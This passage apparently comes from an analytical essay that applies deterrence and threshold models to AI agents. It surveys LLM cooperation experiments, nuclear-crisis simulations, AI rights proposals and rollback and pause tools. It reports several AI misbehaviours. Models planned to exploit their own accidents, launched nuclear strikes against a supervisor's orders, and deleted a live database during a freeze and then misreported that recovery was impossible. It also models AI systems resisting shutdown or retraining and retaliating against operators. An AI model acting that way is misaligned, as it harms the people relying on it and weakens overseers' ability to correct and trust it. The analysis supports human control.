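An agent can avoid much of the problem by making cooperation more valuable instead of making defeat less harmful. Increasing R from 32 to 48 in the New York experiment would raise the safe limit on forgiveness from 10% to 92% by the undiscounted formulas, and would cut ℓ by more than two-thirds. This is close to the arrangement Jervis preferred, in which a state loses little when another cheats it but a lot if cooperation breaks down.

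Another solution is to compensate victims of unprovoked defection but not cheaters who suffer retaliation. This lowers M without softening the punishment for cheating. Like the defensive alliances that Chassang and Padró i Miquel studied, it requires someone who can tell who defected first.

### Multiplying every payoff for language models

Several research groups have had language models play prisoner's dilemmas with varied payoffs. Most of this work multiplies all four payoffs by the same number. This multiplies F and M equally, so g, ℓ and the threshold don't change. A player who cares only about the stated payoffs should behave the same at every scale. People roughly do so at the modest stakes used in laboratory experiments. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no significant effect of scale in the pooled data, and in one of the experiments they covered, it made no difference whether the payoffs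 were in dollars or cents.

In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. The prompts described the payoffs as penalties to minimize. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got 10. By the formulas above, g is 0.5 and ℓ is 1. The researchers multiplied these penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10 and ran ten-round games in English and Vietnamese.

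GPT-4o defected more as the penalties shrank, Mistral Large did the opposite, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear trend. In Vietnamese, at the smallest scale, Haiku seemed to treat the task as maximizing its penalties instead of minimizing them.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) later ran a much larger experiment with newer models in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. They kept the same penalties but used ten scales, from 0.01 to 1,000, and five languages. Each of five models played against a copy of itself, for 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions in total. The prompt included the number of rounds and described each player as either "cooperative" or "selfish".

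| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest | As the numbers grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | Dips among the fractions, then recovers |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | Rises, then levels off |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | Stays fairly high |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | Falls slightly |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | Changes from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating |

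All five models' behavior changed with the size of the penalty by more than chance would explain. The changes were largest at the low end of the range, where the penalties were fractions. The models showed no common pattern between the original penalties and penalties a thousand times as large.

The effect of the one-line persona also depended on the scale. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative. For Qwen at the smallest scales, the gap was 91 percentage points. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini responded in the expected direction, the persona made little difference to GPT, and Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when called selfish. Han and colleagues do not claim to know why. One possible explanation is that the models mistook large penalties for large rewards, which would lead them to play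 the roles backwards. The Arabic and Chinese prompts made this mistake easy to make, since they listed penalties but told the model to maximize its reward. But this cannot be the whole explanation if the reversal also occurs in the other languages.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found the opposite. Their models played a single round and were told to maximize ordinary points, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The prompt said how similar the other agent's decision-making was to the model's own, from 0% to 100%. Five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, made essentially the same choices when the researchers multiplied every payoff by 3 or by 10.

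The two results conflict less than they appear to. Kundu and colleagues only increased the payoffs, while most of the change that Han and colleagues recorded came from reducing them. The single-round prompts also told the models plainly to maximize their points, with no criminal interrogation or persona. Kundu and colleagues collected ten answers for each condition, too few to detect a shift of 8 points, which is all that Claude Haiku 4.5 showed across the ten scales in the much larger study.

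Changes unrelated to payoffs can affect cooperation just as much. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, gave GPT-5.2 the same description of a strategic, payoff-maximizing player in different layouts, such as a paragraph or a table. The layout alone changed its cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points over ten rounds, while the same change shifted another model's rate by 1 point. An experimenter who changed ℓ and saw cooperation rise by 20 points in one model, with one prompt, would therefore learn very little about the effect of ℓ.

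### Experiments that come closer to the loss itself

Some experiments on language models change the incentives, but they don't vary ℓ alone. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated an earlier human experiment with six models, varying the chance of another round. A longer expected game raises F and leaves M unchanged. People cooperated in 9% of rounds when there was no chance of another, 27% when the chance was 50% and 38% when it was 75%. The models also cooperated more when the game might continue, but they applied such rules more rigidly than people and adapted less to changes.

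Huynh and colleagues also ran a public goods game, in which three agents each decide whether to put 10 units into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by a set factor and splits it equally among all three, whether or not they contributed. A lone contributor loses 6.3 units if the factor is 1.1, 3.3 if it is 2, and only 0.3 if it is 2.9. Contributions rose with the factor for all three models in both languages. The smaller loss from being cheated may not explain this rise, because a higher factor also reduces the gain from free-riding by the same amount and increases the reward for full cooperation, from 1 unit each at the lowest factor to 19 at the highest.

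The similarity experiments have the same limitation. In one version, Kundu and colleagues gave each player 3 extra points whenever the other cooperated, which cut both g and ℓ from 1 to 0.25. In the standard game, all the recent models they tested defected practically every time when they had no information about similarity. When given a similarity score, most switched to full cooperation once the score reached between 60% and 80%. With the extra points, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once the score reached between 10% and 30%, but GPT-5.4 mini still defected at every score.

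The models' written reasoning gives some idea of how changing ℓ alone would affect their choices. Qwen treated a score of 40% as a 40% chance that the other agent would copy its choice, and assumed that the other agent would otherwise defect. Cooperating was then worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points and defecting was worth 1, so Qwen defected. By the same reasoning, it would cooperate whenever the score exceeded ℓ/(1 + ℓ). In one answer, Gemini used a formula equivalent to g/(1 + g), which ignores the loss from being cheated. Both formulas give a cutoff of 50% in the standard game, where g and ℓ both equal 1. If only the sucker's payoff changed, from 0 to 0.8, Qwen's cutoff would drop to 17% and Gemini's would stay at 50%.

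Kundu and colleagues report that the models most often assumed, as Qwen did, that an agent that did not copy them would defect. Many of them should therefore respond to changes in ℓ. GPT-5.4 mini probably would not, because it usually treated the other agent's choice as independent of its own. In a single round, a player who reasons that way gains by defecting even against one who is certain to cooperate, so F is negative and lowering ℓ would not help.

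An experimenter could easily test the effect of ℓ directly by setting T at 25, R at 23 and P at 21, with a 75% chance of another round, and comparing a sucker's payoff of 5 with one of 19. Both cases have g = 1, but ℓ is 8 with the lower payoff and 1 with the higher, for which the pooled human cooperation rates were 0% and 40% respectively. These payoffs also avoid fractions, penalties and minus signs. The experimenter would still have to repeat the comparison with several prompt layouts, and in each model separately, before attributing a change in cooperation to ℓ.

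## Retaliatory capacity in the hands of AI agents

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave language models simulated nuclear arsenals, whereas a player who is cheated in a laboratory game can retaliate only by defecting in the next round. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers through 21 crises, for a total of 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself.

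Payne described one state's forces as highly survivable and the other's as moderately survivable. By Wohlstetter's reasoning, leaders with such forces can risk waiting.

### How a turn worked

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, then publicly signaled its intentions and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at once. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points ended the game.

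Payne also added hidden accidents. Depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation, any action from nuclear signaling upwards had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of being replaced by one that was one to three steps more aggressive. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. That side could admit the accident in its public statement, as Schelling advised governments to do, or say nothing.

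Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and some models planned to benefit from their own accidents. After one accident, Gemini wrote that its rival probably now thought Gemini was more reckless than it was, and that Gemini would use this impression to secure its gains.

### The first-strike scenario

One of Payne's seven scenarios resembled Schelling's householder and burglar. According to the prompt, the rival was preparing a massive nuclear strike. Whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, while whoever hesitated faced annihilation. In the threshold formula, this scenario maximizes M, the cost of a missed threat, and raises p, the probability of hostility.

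Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2, chose all-out nuclear war by turn 4. It reasoned that it was losing its chance to strike first and that GPT-5.2 had signaled a "final nuclear warning" three turns in a row. No other model deliberately chose all-out war in any game.

Claude received the same warning in a game against Gemini and first ordered its forces back to their pre-crisis positions. It pointed out that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate, and that acting on a flawed report could start the war it was trying to prevent. Claude later built up its forces and won. Both models faced the same stakes, so their responses differed because of how far each believed the warning.

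### Restraint and its price

Models de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions for which Payne could observe the rival's next move. These actions included alerts and threats as well as strikes. For actions at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, Payne gives 18% in one place and 14% in another. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often models de-escalated after conventional moves.

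Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and the models never chose any of them, even when they were losing. The mildest action they chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of choices.

GPT-5.2 was the most patient of the three in games without a deadline, and it lost all four it played against other models. It signaled restraint and acted accordingly, so its rivals learned they could safely advance. In a game with a deadline, it wrote that its "retaliation capacity is intact" but that it would not start a nuclear spiral while it still had conventional options. Payne nevertheless uses this remark to explain the losses in games without a deadline.

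The remark is close to what Wohlstetter hoped to hear from a government with well-protected bombers. But an intact arsenal did not stop rivals from taking territory a little at a time, the kind of lesser aggression that Snyder's paradox predicts. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, the game ran all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signaling.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under a deadline. It won six of eight such games and went at least as far as a limited nuclear strike in all of them. Two ended in all-out war, both because the accident rule escalated GPT-5.2's chosen move, which was a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of limited strikes in the other. A force that can survive an attack gives its owner time, but that is of little use to a player that will lose on the next turn.

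Payne suspects that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 less likely to escalate, but notes that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. If Payne is right, GPT-5.2 might have held back just as much if its weapons had been exposed to attack.

The rules of the game also made retaliation less useful than it would be in a real crisis. Under Payne's combat formula, evenly matched nuclear forces lost only about 18% of their strength per turn in an all-out exchange, so most weapons would have survived. But the game stopped as soon as one side led by five points, and nearly nine games in ten ended that way, before the loser could fire its remaining weapons. A model that could win on the current turn therefore faced no second strike, while a model that held back lost ground whenever it chose the milder action.

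Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence, and that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so the effect of the deadline is hard to separate from that of the scenario. Survivability also never varied on its own, because it was fixed in each state's description along with its army's size and its leader's temperament. A better test would run the same crisis with high and low survivability and let the loser retaliate. Nobody appears to have done this or repeated the original tournament.

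In the closest follow-up, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) points out that Payne ran every game in English, and found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. If language can change recommendations this much, a single set of English prompts is a weak basis for conclusions about how models respond to a secure arsenal.

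### The same question asked five times

A much larger study tests how consistent such recommendations are. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action, varied which country was making the decision, and repeated every prompt five times with the answer options in random order. This produced about 380,000 responses.

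In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of nuclear answers ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its responses.

All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model, with full agreement on 72% of prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model. DeepSeek was the least consistent, with full agreement on 25%.

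This inconsistency could weaken deterrence, because a government that knew its rival relied on a model whose advice varied would have more reason to strike first, as Schelling's steady player does when facing an erratic one.

The benchmark does not show whether models wait longer when their side could survive a first strike. Jensen and colleagues varied only the country and some added sentences, such as one describing the situation as a threat to national survival. In one scenario, conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. Gemini, advising the United States, recommended a nuclear threat because the attacks endangered the country's ability to strike second. Wohlstetter would have predicted this reaction, but the benchmark has no matching version in which the arsenal is safe.

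Averaged over the eight models, 31% of recommendations to North Korea were nuclear, compared with 10% of those to the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some differences may be appropriate, because countries have different nuclear strategies. The gap might also reflect an assumption that North Korea's forces are easier to destroy, but the study cannot separate that from everything else the models have learned about the country.

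### What an agent would need in order to hit back

Most AI agents will never advise a government on nuclear war, and one that buys supplies for a firm faces smaller dangers. A rival could take over its account, corrupt its records or get it suspended with a false complaint. Any of these could count as a first strike, since it disables the agent before it can respond.

The agent itself does not have to survive an attack, because a firm can often start a new copy within minutes, whereas the Air Force could not quickly replace a destroyed bomber wing. The firm mainly needs a trustworthy record of what happened and a person with the authority to act on it. It should keep both out of reach of anyone who has taken over the agent.

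A nuclear attack might kill the leaders who have to order retaliation, but a firm's managers will usually still be able to respond the next day. If the evidence is safe, they lose little by taking a day to find out who was responsible, so the agent does not need the power to punish anyone on its own.

| Penalty | What must survive the attack | Who can decide | Harm if the wrong party gets the blame |
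|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing further business | A record of who cheated | The agent | Lost trade, which can resume |
| Reporting the attacker to others | The evidence | The owner, or the agent for routine reports | A damaged reputation, which takes longer to repair |
| Claiming money under a contract or in court | The evidence and the owner's legal rights | The owner, then an outside judge | Limited, if the judge checks the evidence |
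| Damaging the attacker's systems | The agent's own means of attack | The agent, if the response has to be fast | Possibly severe and permanent, with a risk of counterattack |

The first three penalties resemble what firms already do to partners who cheat them. Only the last resembles a nuclear second strike.

### Why some power to punish helps

An agent that can punish an attacker afterwards has less reason to act on weak evidence beforehand. The prospect of punishment can also deter attackers who might otherwise exploit the agent's patience. Suppose an attacker gains 10 by cheating an agent that waits, and would lose 40 if the agent's owner later punished it. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of punishment is below 25%. If the attacker knows that the owner's evidence will survive and puts the chance at 50%, its expected penalty is 20, which exceeds its gain, so it does better to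 leave the agent alone.

The laboratory games and GPT-5.2's losses both support mild retaliation, such as tit for tat. But refusing further business deters only a partner that wants more business. An attacker that plans to cheat once and disappear loses nothing from the refusal, so the agent's owner needs another way to deter it, such as a penalty that a third party can impose.

The case for letting agents attack their attackers is much weaker. An agent may blame the wrong party, and an adversary could cause this by posing as someone else, leading two harmless agents to fight each other. An agent that retaliated wrongly in 2% of doubtful incidents would have a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 50 such incidents, if the errors were independent. If a thousand firms used the same model, one misleading signal could cause many of their agents to retaliate wrongly at once.

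### Retaliation against the people in charge

The strongest objection to giving agents retaliatory capacity is that it could weaken people's ability to correct or stop them. Firms switch off, retrain and replace AI systems for ordinary reasons. An agent may be unable to tell this from an attack, especially if the attacker is using the owner's stolen account. If an agent could punish whoever disabled it, it could punish its own operator for fixing a fault.

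Two countries can both gain when each hesitates to attack the other. An operator and an agent are different, because people need to be able to stop a faulty agent without hesitating. A needless shutdown usually does little harm, so the operator's threshold for shutting an agent down should be low.

Suppose an operator loses 1 unit from a needless shutdown and 99 from leaving a dangerous agent running. The operator should stop the agent once the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1%. If the agent can impose a loss of 50 on anyone who stops it, whether or not it was dangerous, the operator loses 51 from a needless shutdown. Stopping a dangerous agent means a loss of 50, only 49 less than leaving it running. The operator's threshold therefore rises from 1% to 51%. In a nuclear crisis this extra patience might prevent a war, but here it means that an operator who sees a 50% chance that an agent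 is dangerous will leave it running.

An operator who expected an agent to become too dangerous to stop would have a reason to shut it down while that was still safe. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a similar danger between governments. A state that expects advanced AI to give its rival complete dominance has a reason to start a war before that happens, particularly if the rival cannot credibly promise restraint.

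An order to hold back would not be enough to restrain an armed agent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models, including GPT-4o and o1, in simulated crises. Some carried out nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not eliminate this disobedience. Those models are now old and the crises were artificial, but an operator would need good evidence that newer models obey orders before relying on them to do so.

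It is better for the owner to hold the power to punish. The agent can keep records and refuse to deal with a suspected cheat, while anything harsher can wait for a person's approval. If no approval comes, nothing irreversible happens, as with the bombers under fail-safe. The owner can switch the agent off without facing retaliation, and can still punish an attacker who disables it.

### Contracts and property for AI systems

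That arrangement assumes that the owner is on the agent's side. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider future AI systems whose goals conflict with those of people in general. These systems can reason strategically and are strong enough that they might escape human control, but not strong enough to be sure of winning a fight. Salib and Goldstein think current systems are too weak to fit this description.

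Under present law an AI system is property, and its owner may change or delete it at will. If the system's goals differ from the owner's, the owner has good reason to do so and the system has good reason to prevent it. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict with these payoffs, where an attack by people includes shutting down or retraining the system.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
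|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

This game is the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each multiplied by a thousand. The cost of a false alarm, F, is −2,000, which means that a side gains 2,000 by acting on one. Reducing M, the cost of a missed threat, therefore cannot make either side wait.

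Threats of punishment do not help in this model, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A limited capacity to retaliate does not help either. Salib and Goldstein argue that each side would want its first attack to disable the other permanently, since a survivor could regroup and strike back. Only a retaliatory capacity that was almost certain to survive would make such an attack pointless, and people could not stop a system that had it.

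Salib and Goldstein next consider giving AIs a basic right not to be deleted or given new goals. In their example, when people exploit an AI and it does not resist, this right raises its payoff from 0 to 1,500. The right reduces the AI's loss from being exploited, and because a war would bring it only 1,000, it now does better to obey. But the peace is fragile, because the AI would fight if it expected 2,000 from a war. For the peace to hold, the AI would also have to believe that people would keep honouring the right as AI systems grew more powerful, and Salib and Goldstein see no way to make that promise credible.

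They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for basic wrongs. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, they note that corporations and nation-states already have such rights. A treaty in which people and AI systems promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because after a breach nobody would be left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as one in which people supply computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Each exchange leaves both sides better off, and a war would end all future exchanges.

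Trade raises F in the threshold formula. Suppose it increases the value of lasting peace to each side from 3,000 to 6,000 and leaves the other payoffs alone. F and M are then both 1,000, so the threshold is 50%. If peace is worth 10,000, F is 5,000 and the threshold is 83%. Trade thus turns the prisoner's dilemma into a Stag Hunt, which is a large improvement, but mutual fear remains a problem because each side still does best to attack if it is sure that the other will.

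An AI system with savings and contracts would also have something to lose, so a court could fine it for fraud or violence as it would fine a company.

Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights would not prevent every conflict, and they address the worry that AI systems might use their earnings to become more dangerous. They think the rights, where they made any difference, would on balance make peace more likely. This conclusion depends on the value of trade growing faster than the value of conquest. A system that kept getting stronger might expect to gain more each year from seizing everything and less from buying what people could sell it.

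They respond to the worry about human labour by arguing that trade can continue even if AI systems become better than people at every task. An AI system might still gain by leaving less valuable work to people and spending its time on something better. This standard argument from comparative advantage shows that trade could remain worthwhile, but not that it would be worth more to the system than the land, energy and computers that people use.

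The promise to respect contracts has a weakness similar to the one Salib and Goldstein find in a right against deletion, since a legislature could repeal either. Their partial answer is that people would give up profitable trade if they broke the promise. This makes the promise believable as long as the trade is worth more than what people could gain by confiscating the systems' property.

The proposal would also limit people's ability to correct AI systems. A contract is of little use to a system whose owner can delete it or rewrite its goals before it collects what it has earned, so effective rights would probably have to restrict when owners may do those things. For systems that people can still switch off safely, people would be giving up some control to prevent a war that the systems are too weak to start. The proposal makes more sense for systems that people can no longer control reliably,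 but people would then be bargaining from a much weaker position.

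## Undo, backups and temporary suspension among software agents

A firm that still controls its AI agents can make misplaced trust less harmful in a simpler way, by undoing what the agents did. Suppose a firm shares a database with a supplier's agent, which starts deleting records unusually fast. The agent may have a bug, a thief may be using its credentials, or its owner may be sabotaging the firm. The firm can cut the agent off at once or wait to find out the cause.

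Suppose cutting off a harmless agent costs the firm 10 (F) and losing the database for good costs 1,000 (M). The threshold is then about 1%. If the firm has a backup that costs 20 to restore and works 99% of the time, M falls to about 30 and the threshold rises to 25%. If the backup works only 90% of the time, M is 118 and the threshold is 8%, so most of the benefit comes from raising reliability from 90% to 99%. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data.

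### The database that could be restored after all

In July 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, during a freeze on changes. The agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback to an earlier saved state was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to a post of his that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

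An owner's response to an incident depends on what he believes M to be. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's account, he would have treated a recoverable loss as permanent. The Replit agent was probably just mistaken, but a hostile agent could make the same false statement deliberately, for example to extract a ransom. An owner therefore needs to test restoration in advance, with tools that the agent doesn't control.

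Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones, improving the rollback system and adding a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything.

Rolling back has drawbacks too. Replit warns, in a passage quoted by The Stack, that a rollback discards everything done after the chosen point, including the user's edits, database changes and the conversation with the AI. The loss grows when many agents share a system. Suppose ten agents work in one database, the system saves a snapshot every four hours, and corrupted records go unnoticed for six hours. On average, the last clean snapshot is two hours older than the damage, so a full rollback discards eight hours of work by each agent, or 80 hours in all. The rollback may also erase the evidence of who caused the damage, unless the owner keeps a copy of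 the logs elsewhere.

### Reversing changes that make things worse

Rollback is cheaper when it covers only one agent's latest changes. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a team of AI agents that repairs faulty cloud services without human help. The system scores how bad a fault is by adding up alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines, each with its own weight, and counts a total crash as infinitely bad. Each attempted repair is a transaction, a group of commands that the system either keeps or reverses as a whole:

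1. The repair agent records the state of the system.
2. It runs up to 20 commands, while a lock keeps every other agent from making changes.
3. It scores the system again. If the score is no worse than at the start, the changes stay. Otherwise an undo agent reverses them, latest first.

STRATUS judges a change by the final score. In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises the score from 15 to 22 while services are down, then lowers it to 11, so the upgrade stays. In another, a faulty software image raises the score to 30, and the undo agent returns it to 15. STRATUS blocks any command it can't reverse, or replaces it with a reversible one. For instance, it replaces a command to delete a file with one that moves the file to a backup volume.

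With GPT-4o as its model, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems in a simulated cloud, and the best competing system solved six. When Chen and colleagues limited STRATUS to one attempt per problem, it solved two. When they let it retry without undoing failed repairs, it solved three and took longer than the full version, because each failed repair left the system in a worse state for the next attempt. Thirteen problems is a small test, and GPT-4o is now an old model, but the gap between three and nine is large. On a second benchmark STRATUS solved half of 18 problems, though often by restarting components, which cleared the simulated faults but usually would not fix a real misconfiguration.

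This design suits agents that cause harm by mistake rather than on purpose. Its guarantee that a repair never leaves the system worse off assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time. A firm cannot assume that about a database it shares with outsiders. The score also misses some kinds of harm. An agent that quietly copies a customer list sets off no alert and breaks no machine, so the system would keep its changes.

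### Cancelling, refunding and trying again

An agent can cancel an airline booking even though it can't restore the airline's computers to an earlier state. Programmers call an action that offsets an earlier one a compensation. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a flight and a hotel and then fails to get a car. The system logs every action with its inputs and results. After a failure, it retries, then asks a language model for an alternative. If neither works, it cancels the completed steps in reverse order, using logged details such as the confirmation number. The system finds out which action cancels which from the developer or the tool's published description, and asks a language model if neither source provides this.

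In the hardest test by Perera and colleagues, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed. The agent passed if it cancelled the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC passed two of three runs, while an ordinary agent passed none, even with instructions on how to recover. With the stronger GPT-5.4, every method failed all three runs, including RAC, which they attributed to hallucination. RAC used a language model to find the cancelling actions in these runs, so a better model did not make that step dependable. Three runs are too few to settle much, but a firm that wants reliable cancellation should probably write its own list of actions and the actions that cancel them.

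Automatic compensation can also get out of control. SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans the whole job in advance, was run with no budget limit in a simulation where a machine had broken down permanently. It replanned ten times and made about 34,000 unnecessary cancellations before it stopped. A real supplier receiving them would have had good reason to suspect an attack.

RAC treats an action with no known compensation as if it does no lasting harm. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because otherwise the system would raise an error over harmless actions such as printing a page. STRATUS instead blocks actions it can't reverse. An agent that deals with strangers is safer with the STRATUS rule, at least for payments, deletions and messages, although it will refuse some legitimate work.

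Sometimes an agent does not know whether there is anything to undo. Suppose it charges a customer $1,200, the payment goes through, and the network drops the confirmation. If the agent tries again, the customer pays twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small language models on 12 business tasks. The agents succeeded in 84% of trials when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation was lost in those same trials, they recovered only 47% of the time. Simply retrying produced a duplicate in 53% of trials. Larger commercial models showed the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault.

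One remedy is to put a unique number on each request so that the other service can ignore repeats. Agents always recovered on the three services that recognized these numbers, but most services did not, and the average improvement across all tasks could have been due to chance. A private log of the agent's own actions barely helped, because it could not show whether the other side had carried out the request. Recovery therefore depends on what both sides have built. Failed recovery can also cause suspicion, since a customer who pays twice can't easily tell a clumsy retry from fraud.

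### Returning an agent to a known state

If someone has tampered with an agent, its owner has to restore the database and also reverse any changes to the agent's instructions and tools. Otherwise the agent may do the same damage again. Some agents now make such changes themselves to improve their performance. In *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposed one change for each of 600 tasks, along with a way to undo it. The researchers then ran each change and its undo from many starting states and checked whether the original state came back.

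Even a simple change can be hard to undo. If an agent raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the new setting contains no trace of the old one, so the undo program has to record the 30 beforehand, and also whether the setting existed at all. Of the 600 changes, 197 improved the agent but failed the undo test. Asking the model to repair its undo programs in the ordinary way fixed none of them. According to an automated check, the available undo commands were sufficient for only 48. Once the researchers added commands for files, network connections and the order of processing steps, 191 became reversible, and the model could write a working undo for nearly all of the newly reversible ones. The system's designers had to supply those commands because the model could not make up for their absence by retrying.

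Other damage has no single correct repair. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced BackBench, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent has already caused harm on a desktop computer and must repair it within 15 or 50 steps. In one task, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a company-wide chat channel. A good recovery involves deleting the message, checking who still has access, sharing the file with the right team and telling people what happened.

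Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 draft ten recovery plans per task and trained a small model on 1,130 human comparisons to pick the best. They estimate that people would prefer the chosen plans to Claude's unaided work 67% of the time. This figure measures preference, not how much harm the agent repaired, and the raters often disagreed with one another. They generally preferred fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones. That is sensible after an accident, but a quick repair after a break-in may leave open the route the attacker used.

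In BackBench, the agent is also told that something has gone wrong, whereas in practice somebody has to notice. Li and colleagues add that a firm with good recovery tools may spend less on prevention. Most of the evidence for such tools comes from test environments. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on reliable cloud software, found only one study of these practices in deployed agent applications.

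### Pausing an agent that may be harmless

Recovery deals with harm that has already happened. A firm can also limit further harm by restricting a suspected agent while it investigates, and milder restrictions let a harmless agent keep doing part of its job.

| Response | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Cost if the agent is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | Any further action | Use of data it has already sent out | Its work stops, and so does work that depends on it |
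| Let it read but not write | Deletions and false records | Theft of data | Its updates wait |
| Delay its payments and deletions | Losses that somebody notices in time | Theft, and harm that nobody notices | Honest payments arrive late |
| Move it to an isolated copy of the system | Damage to live data | Theft of whatever the copy contains | Somebody has to check its work and merge it later |

A defender can also use the isolated copy to study the attacker. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, point out that cutting off a compromised machine reduces the risk but may alert the attacker, while leaving it running in a controlled environment lets the defender learn what the attacker wants. Li and Zhu list disruption to normal operations among the drawbacks a defender has to weigh, but don't quantify it.

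No published study appears to have measured how much firms lose by suspending harmless agents, but detectors' error rates give some idea of how often it could happen. The best detector that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 1.7% of benign agent cards. A monitor of agents' behaviour with the same error rate, checking every hour and making independent errors, would each day pause about a third of harmless agents at least once. Real errors would cluster on agents with unusual jobs, so fewer agents would be paused, but each of them would be paused more often.

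The timing of a pause also matters, because an agent stopped between booking a flight and booking a hotel leaves its customer with half a trip. *UndoBench*, by Sah and colleagues, suggests that stopping is safest before a change begins. When a fault occurred before a change had begun, agents caused no duplicates, whichever recovery method they used. When it occurred partway through a change, retrying, numbered requests and private logs all failed on the tasks tested. A supervisor should therefore usually block the agent's next change and let the current one finish, unless the current one looks dangerous.

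A firm that can repair damage from backups interrupts far fewer honest agents. Take the firm from the start of this section, and suppose that pausing a harmless agent costs it 1. Suppose also that, without a backup, an early pause reduces the loss from a hostile agent from 1,000 to 50. By the rule for choosing among three actions, the firm should pause the agent when its suspicion is above 0.1% and cut it off above 15%. If a backup lowers the loss to 30 without a pause and 20 with one, the firm can wait until its suspicion passes 9% before pausing the agent and 31% before cutting it off.

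Letting a paused agent back in is a separate decision. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that lifting restrictions before removing the threat brings back the original danger, and suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" for checks. He is writing about disasters, but the advice also applies to a stolen password. If the firm restores its data and restarts the agent with the same password, the thief can log in again.

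### Leaks, payments and attacks on the backups

Rollback can't undo some kinds of harm. A firm can replace a leaked password to stop further use, but it can't make a competitor forget a leaked customer list. It can correct a false message, but people may already have acted on it. It can recover a completed payment only if the recipient returns it, which a thief won't do, or if a bank or court intervenes. Compensation works well with honest partners, but they are the ones the firm needs least protection from.

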